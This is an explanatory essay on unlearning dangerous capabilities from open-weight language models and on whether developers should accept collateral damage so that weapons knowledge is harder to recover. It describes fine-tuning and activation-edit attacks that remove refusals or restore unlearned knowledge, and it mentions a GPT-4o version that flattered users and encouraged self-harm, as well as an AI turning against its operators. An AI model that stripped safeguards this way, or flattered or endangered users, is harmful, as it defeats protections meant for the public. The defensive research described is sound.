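# Accepting collateral damage to make dangerous AI capabilities hard to recover

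## Background: why suppressed abilities come back, and the case for accepting damage

In AI safety, collateral damage is the useful ability a model loses when its developer tries to remove a dangerous one. For example, a language model that knows enough biology to help a student prepare for an exam may also know things that would help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer would like to remove only the weapons knowledge, but after an attempt to do so, a little further training usually brings it back. Some researchers have therefore considered letting the model lose legitimate abilities too, or removing some on purpose, if that makes the dangerous knowledge harder for an attacker to recover. Whether this trade is ever worthwhile depends partly on how models store what they learn and on who can change them afterwards.

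### Weights, fine-tuning and release

A language model is a very large file of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these numbers weights, the parameters a model uses to process inputs and generate outputs. During training, a program repeatedly shows the model a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining, the first stage, does this over trillions of words and word fragments and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model, using a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a developer might fine-tune one to decline requests for weapons advice. Both use the same procedure, and anyone who has the weights can run it.

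An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but people who could never afford that can adapt an open model to a minority language or to legal drafting, and can keep private data on their own machines while they do it. They don't give up much quality either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

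A developer cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it serves from its own computers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to switch, but every existing copy would have kept working. Websites that host models can take a file down, which stops casual users, but anyone with a saved copy can keep it and pass it on. The developer also has no central point from which to observe what people do with the model, as the *Frontier Open-Weight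 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. Whoever runs the model can switch off filters that screen its inputs and outputs, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves.

Closed models, whose weights stay on the developer's servers, face the same problem in two ways. The first is theft, which would give the thief the same access to the weights as someone who downloads an open model. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft, though research suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. The second is legal. Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service, training a version of the model on examples the customer sends. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how researchers removed a closed model's protections this way, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues from an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo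 that the weakness exists wherever a company sells fine-tuning access. Unlike the publisher of an open model, the company can inspect the examples and close the account.

### How developers suppress an ability, and why the change is thin

Refusal training is the main safeguard in ordinary use. Developers fine-tune the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it declines requests like them. This changes how the model responds but does little to push it to lose what it knows about the subject. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) states that the abilities therefore stay in the weights, so a small fine-tuning run or a single edit to one direction in the model's internal activity can remove the refusals. One published attack, on a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, cost under $200 in computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility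 Model (MAIAM)*.

Unlearning aims deeper. The developer assembles a forget set, made of examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, made of examples that preserve or check everything else, and trains on both together. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, give a recipe that shows the moving parts. As a model reads, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. The recipe trains the model to reduce a sum of two penalties:

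total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on forget-set text and a deliberately unhelpful target. In the published form of the method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the target is a random direction. The retain loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on retain-set text and the original model's activations on the same text. Training reduces the sum of the two losses, with the retain loss weighted by α, so the activations on weapons-related text move towards the target while those on other text stay close to the original. With a higher α, training preserves more of the neighbouring knowledge but removes the weapons-related knowledge less thoroughly.

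The same project supplied the standard test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The published edition of *The WMDP Benchmark* contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Questions about the dangerous knowledge itself would help weapon-makers, so the question-writers chose knowledge that is a precursor to it, closely related to it or a component of it. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. A model that scores near that level probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. To see what else a model has lost, researchers commonly use MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice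 questions on 57 subjects across the sciences and humanities.

An early version of the recipe took Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP's biology questions. Its average MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores in virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the target, fell sharply. This was partly due to the choice of retain set. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers for this purpose, but the method worked better with text unlike the forget set, because similar text risked teaching the forgotten material back. They used Wikipedia articles instead, so nothing in the training showed the model how to separate general virology from weapons material. They didn't attempt unlearning for chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. They also conceded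 that their method does not stop anyone from teaching the material back to an open model.

Later work supports that concession. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), Qwen3-8B's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 64.8% to 38.9% after a common form of unlearning, then rose to 61.0% within 25 steps of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Inventors of resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands of training examples or more, but when other teams attack them, the best results hold for only several hundred steps.

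The usual explanation for why a little training can restore so much of a suppressed ability is that unlearning, like refusal training, changes a model's behaviour but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Training only requires a different output, and blocking access to knowledge takes a smaller change than removing it. Sondej, in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, hypothesizes that unlearning then stalls because a hidden ability no longer affects the output, so the error signal that training sends back through the network no longer reaches the ability or weakens it. Proud and Fram saw something similar in models that RMU had made much worse at picking out true completions. The same models identified the right answer for every fact tested when the question was in yes-or-no form. Researchers disagree about how to establish that knowledge has really gone, and according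 to *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), even real removal would not guarantee that recovery is slow.

### Precise removal and entangled degradation

Nobody in this debate expects to make recovery impossible. An attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch, and Casper and colleagues conclude that practical techniques can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. The debate is therefore about how difficult a developer can make recovery for an attacker, and how much doing so burdens everyone else.

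Proud and Fram express the developer's trade-off as two conditions that an edit to the weights must satisfy. The loss of retained ability must stay below a limit, ε, and the model's score on the dangerous task must stay below a threshold, τ, after any attack within a budget B and however the question is asked. Precise removal tries to meet both conditions with ε close to zero. If it worked, the virologist, the security engineer and the student would notice no difference, and the attacker would find nothing to recover.

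Entangled degradation drops the requirement that ε be small, or at least changes when the loss occurs. The developer ties the dangerous ability to useful ones, so that a model can only lose or regain them together. An attacker who wants the weapons knowledge back must rebuild much of the model's ordinary competence too, or settle for a model that can recite forbidden facts but do little with them. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes one version, in which the developer prepares the weights so that an attacker's updates become "highly collateral", meaning that each update towards the harmful goal breaks other skills. A user who never fine-tunes such a model might never notice the difference. In other versions, the model is already worse when it is released.

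### Five premises

The case for accepting collateral damage needs five premises. The first is that removing only the dangerous capability isn't enough, because if it were, nobody would have a reason to accept the damage.

1. Narrow suppression is cheap to reverse. An edit small enough to leave everything else alone is also small enough for an attacker to undo with little data. Supporters of this premise can point to the recovery results above, to Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, who say that unlearning after pretraining can be rapidly undone, and to the narrowest edits that Proud and Fram tried, where eight examples restored at least half of what a model had lost.

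2. Some dangerous abilities cannot be separated from useful ones. A person who can find a flaw in a program in order to mend it can also find one in order to exploit it, and the same may be true of a model. Where one body of knowledge serves both purposes, a developer who takes away the danger takes away the use as well.

3. Wider damage makes recovery dearer. The more a model has lost, the more an attacker has to put back before the model is worth having. Casper and colleagues observe that defences which survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to cost a model much of its general knowledge and fluency. The premise asks for more than that correlation, since the damage has to be what buys the resistance. If it is only a by-product of rough methods, a developer gains nothing by accepting more of it.

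4. The added cost stops enough people to outweigh what is lost. Here the argument leaves engineering for arithmetic about human beings. Many users have neither the skill nor the motive to strip out a safeguard, and a determined, well-funded group may pay almost any price. The premise needs people in between, whom a higher price would turn away and who would otherwise have done serious harm. The price also has to be high in money and effort and not merely in training steps: Casper and colleagues warn that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how far the difficulty of obtaining suitable training data would hold attackers back.

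5. Someone is entitled to accept that loss for everyone. A developer chooses the damage, and the people who bear it are mostly elsewhere: the hospital that wanted to adapt the model, or the security team that needed it to understand an attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning security knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. The premise says that some person or body may nonetheless make that choice on the others' behalf.

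A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, one could agree that narrow edits don't last but doubt that broad ones do any better, or accept all the engineering claims but deny that a company has the right to settle the question alone. Even if damage worked, there would be little reason to damage a finished model if a developer could get the same resistance, with less loss to users, by withholding dangerous material during pretraining.

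### Where the arguments come from

AI safety researchers developed much of this reasoning on LessWrong, an online forum where they publish and debate proposals. In 2023 Stephen Casper, later the first author of the survey of open problems quoted above, proposed there that developers should "scope down" models used in high-stakes settings so that they know only what their jobs require. Casper argued that unwanted abilities resurface under clever prompts or a little extra training because fine-tuning makes only shallow changes to mechanisms that pretraining has already established.

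Scoping could work by blacklist, with the developer naming the abilities to remove, or by whitelist, with the model keeping what its purpose needs and forgetting the rest. A whitelist also covers dangers nobody has thought of, and it makes forgetting useful, though engineers normally treat it as a defect. Casper accepted removing a wide range of abilities, but not indiscriminately. In Casper's view, a model scoped away from bioterrorism should still be a helpful general assistant and pass a school biology exam, and a method that removed mathematics and physics along with biotechnology would be a cause for concern.

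In 2024, Fabien Roger argued for removing information from a model's weights. Most unlearning researchers had been satisfied if a model failed to answer, or if outsiders failed to extract the answer. Roger wanted the information gone, partly to keep it from people who might misuse it and partly because an AI system that turned against its operators would have a harder time without certain specialised knowledge. Roger's experiments with Aghyad Deeb suggested that existing methods were much closer to refusal training than to removal. Roger still thought removal was possible, through methods such as training a model on false facts until it can't distinguish true information from false, running memorisation in reverse, or filtering the pretraining data. But Roger also thought that developers could not reasonably remove some abilities in this strong sense, and that the range of these abilities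 would grow as models became more powerful.

The discussion that followed raised the possibility that removing knowledge very precisely could itself make that knowledge easy to recover. If a developer could remove everything about Harry Potter from a model and nothing else, the model might be left with a gap of exactly that shape, and a few passages from the books might be enough to restore the whole story. To prevent this, the developer would have to fill the gap with something else. The reply was that a gap so easy to refill offers little assurance to begin with, because someone misusing the model, or the model itself, might work out what was missing from the knowledge around it.

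A more recent critique of unlearning on the forum argues that dangerous capabilities can't be separated from useful ones, because nearly every capability serves both good and bad ends. Writing secure code requires a deep understanding of vulnerabilities, and comforting someone in a crisis requires the same insight into human weakness as manipulating them. Even obeying instructions makes a model both more helpful and easier to exploit.

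The critique next covers individual facts. Suppose a model knows A and B, which together imply C, and the developer wants to remove C. Deleting only C achieves little, because a model that can reason will infer it again. Deleting A or B as well removes more than the developer wanted, and disabling inference altogether would make the model useless. The remaining option is to teach the model to reason normally except when the premises are A and B. But neural networks tend to learn simple rules, so such an exception would probably be either shallow and easy to get around or so disruptive that it crippled the model. Another difficulty is that ordinary training specifies the answer the model should give, while unlearning often specifies only the answer it should not give.

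The critique makes an exception for isolated items, such as a private person's data or an obscure fact with few connections to anything else. It advises against expecting unlearning to remove harmful abilities while keeping the benign ones, but it does not recommend causing damage. Still, a developer who accepts the reasoning and insists on removing C anyway has to delete A or B, which is collateral damage.

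Sondej starts from the same record of failure but draws the opposite lesson, that unlearning fails because it is not selective enough. It should be "a precise surgery rather than a lobotomy". For example, there are many ways to make "Paris" a less likely next word after "The capital of France is". The model could forget the fact, or forget what "capital" means, or forget that a noun often follows "is", and the usual methods do some of each. When Sondej made a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, the model also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. Similarly, if dangerous biology knowledge disappears only because the model has lost the ordinary concepts underneath it, then ordinary biology texts, which nobody would think of restricting, may be enough to bring it back. On this account, wide damage is a sign that the unlearning hit the wrong target,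 and it doesn't protect the dangerous knowledge because an attacker can easily repair it.

Sondej proposes avoiding the damage. Most methods damage other abilities and then try to repair them by training on the retain set, which takes a lot of computation and misses some of the damage. Sondej's alternative, Disruption Masking, computes at each step which way each weight should move to worsen performance on the forget set and which way it should move to preserve performance on the retain set. It changes the weight only if the two directions agree. The full method also has a rehearsal stage, in which a copy of the model relearns the unwanted ability, exposing whatever was hidden so that unlearning can continue. Sondej reports that the combination resists recovery better than the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

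Roger objected in the comments that one of Sondej's graphs appeared to show general performance worsening so much that the model would be useless. Roger had also found that methods that rehearse against particular attacks tend to be weak against others. For high-stakes uses, where a developer can't know what attack is coming, Roger expected more from a much less surgical method, which uses random noise to scrub large amounts of material out of the weights. Sondej answered that the graph compared two techniques under deliberately fast training, and that rehearsal had seemed to carry over to other attacks, though Sondej had not checked this rigorously. For removing tendencies such as deceptiveness, rather than facts, Sondej aimed only to withstand attacks that require fewer resources, since resisting every possible fine-tuning attack might be unrealistic.

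## What counts as collateral damage

Roger objected that one of Sondej's graphs seemed to show a useless model, a loss that would affect every user from the day of release. A defence can also cause losses that appear later and affect fewer people. Judging whether a loss is worth accepting requires knowing when it happens and who suffers it.

### Three kinds of loss

Damage at release means that the published model already lacks some useful abilities. Every user gets this weaker model, including those who never fine-tune it, although they may notice only when their questions require the missing abilities.

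Damage on tampering is a loss of useful ability that occurs only when someone fine-tunes the model. Until then the model works normally, so the damage affects only people who fine-tune it, whether for good purposes or bad. Some researchers have deliberately tried to build models that break this way. Anyone who triggers the damage can go back to the original file, but they won't have the fine-tuned version they wanted.

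Loss of adaptability means that the model keeps its existing abilities but learns a new task slowly, badly or not at all when someone fine-tunes it for a legitimate purpose. This harms only the people who need a specialized version and those who would have used it.

Damage on tampering and loss of adaptability can look alike, because fine-tuning gives poor results in both cases. Testing the fine-tuned model on tasks the original could do helps tell them apart. If the model now fails at those tasks, the training has damaged it. If it still does them as well as before but hasn't learned the new task, it has lost adaptability. Either result should be compared with the result of fine-tuning the same model without the defence, since ordinary fine-tuning also fails sometimes.

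Over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request it could have answered, is a different problem from collateral damage. For example, a student might ask how vaccines work and get a warning about weapons. The student may be no better off than with a damaged model, at least until they try another wording. But the model still has the ability, and a little fine-tuning removes refusals, so over-refusal adds almost no work for an attacker. The distinction is somewhat less clear for unlearning, which often hides knowledge without removing it. Still, a refusal is usually easy to recognise, whereas a damaged model tends to give wrong or garbled answers.

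### Accidental, foreseen and deliberate damage

A developer may cause damage without expecting it, may expect it and go ahead anyway, or may cause it on purpose because the protection depends on it. The damage in entangled degradation is deliberate, while most of the damage from ordinary unlearning is accidental or foreseen. Better forecasting could move some of that damage from accidental to foreseen, which would make it harder for developers to claim they were surprised. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) trained simple statistical models to predict, using only information available before unlearning, how much unlearning one set of Wikipedia passages would harm a language model's knowledge of another set. For one combination of language model and unlearning method, the predictions explained 57% to 71% of the variation on a topic that the researchers had held back entirely.

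Deliberate damage is the harder case. "Collateral damage" is a military term for incidental and unwanted harm, especially to civilians, and damage that is itself the means of protection is hardly incidental. Philosophers discuss a similar distinction as the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes it as the idea that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In the standard example, a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die, and a terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's resolve. Defenders of the doctrine think that only the tactical bomber can be justified.

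One traditional version of the doctrine of double effect sets four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The person must not want the bad effect, and must avoid it if they can get the good effect without it. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The good effect must be important enough to make up for the bad one.

The virology knowledge that Zephyr-7B lost in the experiments by Li and colleagues fits these conditions fairly well. The method wasn't meant to protect anyone by removing introductory virology, and Li and colleagues encouraged other researchers to find ways to avoid that loss. Entangled degradation fits badly, because if a developer strips out ordinary biology so that an attacker has to rebuild it, the good effect comes from the missing biology.

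The developer's defence relies on a gap in a file, and the harm to a student who needed the biology is a side effect. If the developer could give every honest user an intact copy without any copy reaching an attacker, the defence would work just as well, so the student's loss isn't part of the plan. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, defends an account of intention that supports this reasoning. It holds that people intend only their goal and the steps they think necessary to reach it, however certain the other effects may be. A soldier who jumps on a grenade to save others intends to absorb the blast but doesn't intend to die. Similarly, the developer would intend to weaken the file and merely foresee the harm to students. The philosopher Warren Quinn instead asked whether an agent involves the victims in order to gain something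 from their involvement, as a terror bomber does with civilians. The developer's plan doesn't need the students to be involved.

Critics reply that if people may describe their intentions this finely, they can call almost any harm a side effect. Someone who kills a suspected plotter could say they intended only their own safety. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has clearly resolved it. The objection has some force here, because a developer who publishes one file for everybody cannot weaken the attacker's copy without weakening the student's.

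Even if the damage is a means, it may still be justified. Quinn thought that more direct harm needs a larger benefit to offset it, but is not always wrong. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and they can regret the disability while intending the operation. The comparison with surgery is imperfect because the patient who loses the leg is also the one who survives, whereas a student who loses the model's help with biology gets only a small share of the public's added safety.

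Some philosophers reject the distinction between intended and foreseen harm because they think only outcomes matter. On that view, a student who can't get help with viral replication has lost the same thing whether the developer planned it, foresaw it or never thought about it, and the developer should compare the harm prevented with the usefulness lost. T. M. Scanlon doubts the doctrine on narrower grounds. He argues that intentions reveal faults in a person's reasoning but do not by themselves make an act permissible or impermissible. Moschella answers that choosing a harm, even with regret, shapes a person's character in a way that accepting a side effect does not, and that nobody could obey a rule against all side effects, since every choice neglects something good. This answer is strongest for acts like killing. Moschella lists knowledge, along with life and health, among the goods that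 nobody may intentionally damage, but deleting facts from a file doesn't remove knowledge that anyone already has.

Damage that itself protects the model is not strictly "collateral", though researchers use the word for it anyway. Correcting the word does little to settle whether the damage is acceptable. But this damage differs from accidental damage in a practical way that should matter even to someone who cares only about outcomes. A developer can reduce accidental damage by using a better method, without losing any protection. When the damage is the protection, reducing it also helps the attacker, so a developer who wants to spare users has to find another way to protect the model.

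### Conditions for a successful defence

Researchers who build defences against harmful fine-tuning have tried to rule out unacceptable damage by definition. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, call a model immunized if it meets four conditions:

1. Resistance. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness and the highest acceptable score. Under strong resistance, harmful fine-tuning never pushes the model past that score, however long it goes on. Under weak resistance it eventually does, but only after more training steps than the attacker can afford.

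2. Stability. Before any fine-tuning, the immunized model does about as well on harmless tasks as the original.

3. Generalization. The defence also works against harmful examples that the defender never had, at least from the same kind of harm and ideally from other kinds.

4. Trainability. On a harmless task, the immunized model can reach about the same performance as the original in about the same number of training steps.

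Without the stability condition, a developer could "immunize" a model by making it useless. Stability limits the model's damage at release, and trainability limits how much adaptability it can lose. Damage triggered by tampering is harder to judge, because the same collapse helps satisfy resistance when an attacker causes it but violates trainability when a hospital causes it while adapting the model for legitimate use.

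Rosati and colleagues made trainability optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning, but they stressed its importance. Companies and researchers benefit greatly from adapting models, and if a defence prevented this, many people with no bad intentions would want to break it. Later definitions require trainability. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025), fine-tuning must become difficult for the harmful task "but not for other tasks". Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, likewise require an immunized model to keep its general abilities and its capacity to adapt to harmless tasks, although they report that their method only "largely" preserves these.

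Trainability results can be misleading if the model can already do the task, because it will score well after fine-tuning even if it has learned nothing. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that models do poorly until trained on them, such as turning text into structured data. For stability they recommend standard tests, including MMLU, though these can miss a lot of damage.

### How researchers measure the loss

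The retain loss is the easiest measure to obtain, because the training program already computes it. It covers only the text in the retain set, so if that text is Wikipedia articles, the retain loss can stay low even when the model's performance in virology collapses.

Researchers usually run MMLU before and after as well. Imagine a model that averages 60% across the test's 57 subjects, with equal weight for each. A defence lowers its virology score from 50% to 30%, not far above the 25% that guessing would earn, and changes nothing else. The average falls by

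20 ÷ 57 ≈ 0.35 points

to 59.65%. A loss of 0.35 points in every subject would produce the same average, and hardly anyone would notice it. A virology student would certainly notice the loss of 20.

Some researchers pool all the questions instead of weighting subjects equally, as *ICCU* (2026) does. Pooling hides the loss further because virology has relatively few questions. EvalScope, a software package for testing models, lists 166 virology questions, and *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reports 14,079 test questions for all of MMLU. The 20-point loss in virology therefore lowers the pooled score by only 0.24 points.

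Combining MMLU with other tests dilutes the loss again. *Where, What, and How to Forget* divides a model's score after unlearning by its score before, then averages this ratio over five tests. The imaginary model's MMLU ratio would be 59.65 ÷ 60, or 0.994. If its scores on the other four tests didn't change, the average would be 0.999. The paper also reports each test separately, which avoids this further dilution, but the virology loss would still be averaged into the MMLU score.

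For example, Zephyr-7B's MMLU average barely moved, but Li and colleagues found that its virology score had dropped from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance.

Subject scores also have faults, and virology's are among the worst. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts check 100 questions from each subject and found errors in 57% of the virology questions, compared with an estimated 6.49% across the whole test. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, scored 57% on the virology sample but 93% on the questions without errors. Faulty questions like these make a knowledgeable model look mediocre and any later loss look smaller than it is.

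The questions may be too easy for the strongest models. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) reports a top score of 92.38% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. A model that scores this high could lose some expert knowledge and still answer nearly every question correctly.

A more direct approach is to write new questions about topics next to the deleted material. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) took keywords from a forget set, had a language model write harmless questions around them, and discarded any question that the forget set could answer. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%. On the 105 adjacent questions, however, its average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and the share of its answers that got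 the lowest grade rose from zero to 45.7%.

Ko and colleagues also report a much higher figure, 98.7%, which they obtained by training another model to search for questions that the unlearned model would fail. It shows that such questions exist on a range of subjects, but users would encounter them far less often than that. Their attempts to repair the damage are more informative. Using a different unlearning method, they added some of the failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again from the start. The share of adjacent questions with the lowest grade fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, but in the next two rounds, with newly found failures in the retain set, it was 65.2% and then 27.6%. Measurements of one version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

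Damage also reaches beyond adjacent topics. Su and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn passages from one Wikipedia topic at a time and then gave it multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 points on others from the same topic and 2.9 points on unrelated topics. The method in this experiment, gradient ascent, is a crude one that simply makes the forget set less probable and has no retain loss to hold the rest in place. Two gentler methods did much less damage, though it followed the same order. To compare methods that forget to different degrees, they use a ratio:

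damage ratio = log(perplexity rise on other text) ÷ log(perplexity rise on forget set)

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and the rise is its value after unlearning divided by its value before. The damage ratio is the logarithm of the rise on other text divided by the logarithm of the rise on the forget set, the text the model is meant to forget. A ratio near 0 means precise removal, and a ratio of 1 means that predictions worsened as much on the other text as on the forget set. With gradient ascent, perplexity rose on average 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on the same topic and 2.4-fold on unrelated topics, giving ratios of roughly 0.8 and 0.5. Developers who erase a concept from an image generator also find that it gets worse at producing related concepts.

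### Three cases

If a model is weak in virology because its developer unlearned weapons knowledge, the damage is present at release, but its extent depends on what the developer meant to remove. Li and colleagues deliberately targeted expert-level virology, including methods for reconstructing viruses, which a vaccine researcher may need for work. Ko and colleagues count only unintended losses, so their definition would exclude the researcher's loss, even though it would count under a definition that covers any loss of legitimate usefulness. A developer using the narrower definition can report very little damage by choosing a broad forget set, so a fair account has to include the legitimate uses of whatever the developer removed on purpose.

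A model that works perfectly until someone fine-tunes it passes every test described above, including the questions on adjacent topics, because researchers normally run those tests on the model as released. People who only ask it questions lose nothing. An attacker whose copy breaks loses no legitimate use, so that doesn't count as collateral damage either. A security team that fine-tunes the model to study an attack does lose something, and measuring that loss requires fine-tuning the model on harmless material and then running all the tests again.

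Finally, suppose a hospital in Iceland fine-tunes a protected model to write medical notes in Icelandic and gets nothing usable. If the same training works on an unprotected copy, the defence caused the failure. The model may have lost medical knowledge during fine-tuning, which is damage on tampering, or kept that knowledge but failed to learn Icelandic, which is loss of adaptability. Either way, the hospital has no usable model, and English-language tests of the published model would not have revealed the problem. Even if the protected model can learn the task but needs ten times as many examples, a small hospital may not have enough notes, though a large company might. If the model no longer adapts, the hospital also can't correct over-refusal in the usual way, for example by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing to discuss drug doses.

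## What counts as hard to recover

The defence is supposed to make dangerous capabilities hard for an attacker to recover, but it also deprives the Icelandic hospital of a model it could have used. Researchers measure the difficulty of recovery in several ways, which can produce very different results for the same model.

### Measuring the cost

Tamper resistance is what an attacker has to spend before a model is both dangerous and useful again. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* defines it in training steps. Pick an attack, meaning some data and a training procedure, and pick a level of error, ε, at which the model counts as having the ability back. Then

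recovery time = first training step at which error on the dangerous task ≤ ε

Attackers choose their own methods, so a developer can promise only the shortest recovery time across all the attacks they mean to guard against. If recovering a capability takes 10,000 steps with each of nine attacks but 20 steps with a tenth, the model's recovery time is 20 steps.

Steps are an imprecise unit because one step can include six examples or six hundred. Counting tokens, the words and word fragments the model trains on, avoids this problem but doesn't measure how much computing each token takes. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a defence that increases both the number of tokens needed and the computing per token. The protected model needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the unprotected one to reach the same error. Each training step also took about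 7.7 times as much computing as running the model without training it, compared with 3.7 times for the unprotected version.

The skill and data an attacker needs are harder to quantify. An attack that needs an unusual training program may take a specialist an afternoon and be impossible for most other people. Someone who wants to teach a model weapons biology also has to find the right texts, and may not know enough to recognise them.

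A count of steps or tokens also needs a baseline. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that if a model regains an ability in 200 steps, we can't tell from that number alone whether the model still had the knowledge or learned it afresh. The natural baseline is the number of steps or tokens it takes to teach the ability to a model that never had it.

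Glarou and Jaggi measured this cost, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text without its most medical documents. Then they fine-tuned the second on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as the first. For models with about a billion weights this took about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. They score other defences against that figure:

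relative cost = tokens to recover the ability from the defended model ÷ tokens to teach it to the filtered model

Adding RMU to the filtering raised the count to about 150,000 tokens, a relative cost of 1.5. For every model, they used the training settings that got the attacker to that point fastest.

A relative cost far below 1 suggests that the knowledge was never removed. Perfectly precise removal would give a relative cost of about 1, because it would leave the attacker with a model that had never learned the subject. A developer who accepts collateral damage to make recovery harder than that wants a relative cost well above 1. Even a high relative cost can mean little training in absolute terms if the subject takes little training to learn in the first place. Measuring relative cost is also expensive, because it requires training a model from scratch without the subject, and many studies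 compare with the undefended model instead.

### A recovered model has to work

If an attacker trains a protected model on weapons material and the resulting model can't write a coherent paragraph, the attack has failed. But if a hospital fine-tunes the protected model and gets the same result, the hospital has no usable model either.

Researchers disagree about how to score an attack that leaves the model without its general ability. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) stops an attack once the model's perplexity on ordinary text has doubled and records a success for the defence. This convention matters to the paper's results because its own defence works by causing such collapses. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) instead lowers a model's score when it loses general ability under attack. Both choices are reasonable. The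 first shows whether the attacker got what they wanted, and the second penalises a defence that would also ruin the model for a legitimate user.

Collapse also ends only one attempt. The attacker still has the original file and can try again with gentler training, so a defence that relies on collapse has to cause it every time. Researchers who don't check for collapse can make the opposite mistake and count a broken model as a successful attack. Rosati and colleagues warn that the program they used to detect harmful answers sometimes flagged garbled text as harmful.

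### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

Whether unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses it affects how much data an attacker needs to recover it. Suppose an attacker wants to recover a thousand facts but knows only some of them. If the model no longer contains the rest, training it on the known facts won't restore them, and the attacker has to find them elsewhere. But if unlearning only trained the model not to answer questions on the subject, training it to answer some of those questions may bring back all the facts.

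Deeb and Roger set a strict standard for deciding whether unlearning has removed a fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a method has removed that fact, the model's weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model from a world where the year was 1949. Nobody can observe that world to make the comparison, so Deeb and Roger test for hidden knowledge with an attack.

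They first make a model unlearn a set of facts, such as the exact years of twentieth-century events, chosen so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others. They then divide the facts into five groups of 157, retrain the model on four groups (628 facts) and test it on the fifth. The retraining doesn't include the fifth group, so if the model can answer those questions correctly again, its weights must still have held the facts after unlearning.

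Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the forget set less probable while preserving the retain set. The facts came from the list of years, from MMLU and from a version of WMDP without its overlapping questions. For the main results they considered only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the knowledge they were supposed to keep. The measure was

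recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy on it after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% throughout. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing among four options already gives a score of 25%. For example, if the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which recovers about four-fifths of the original's margin over guessing.

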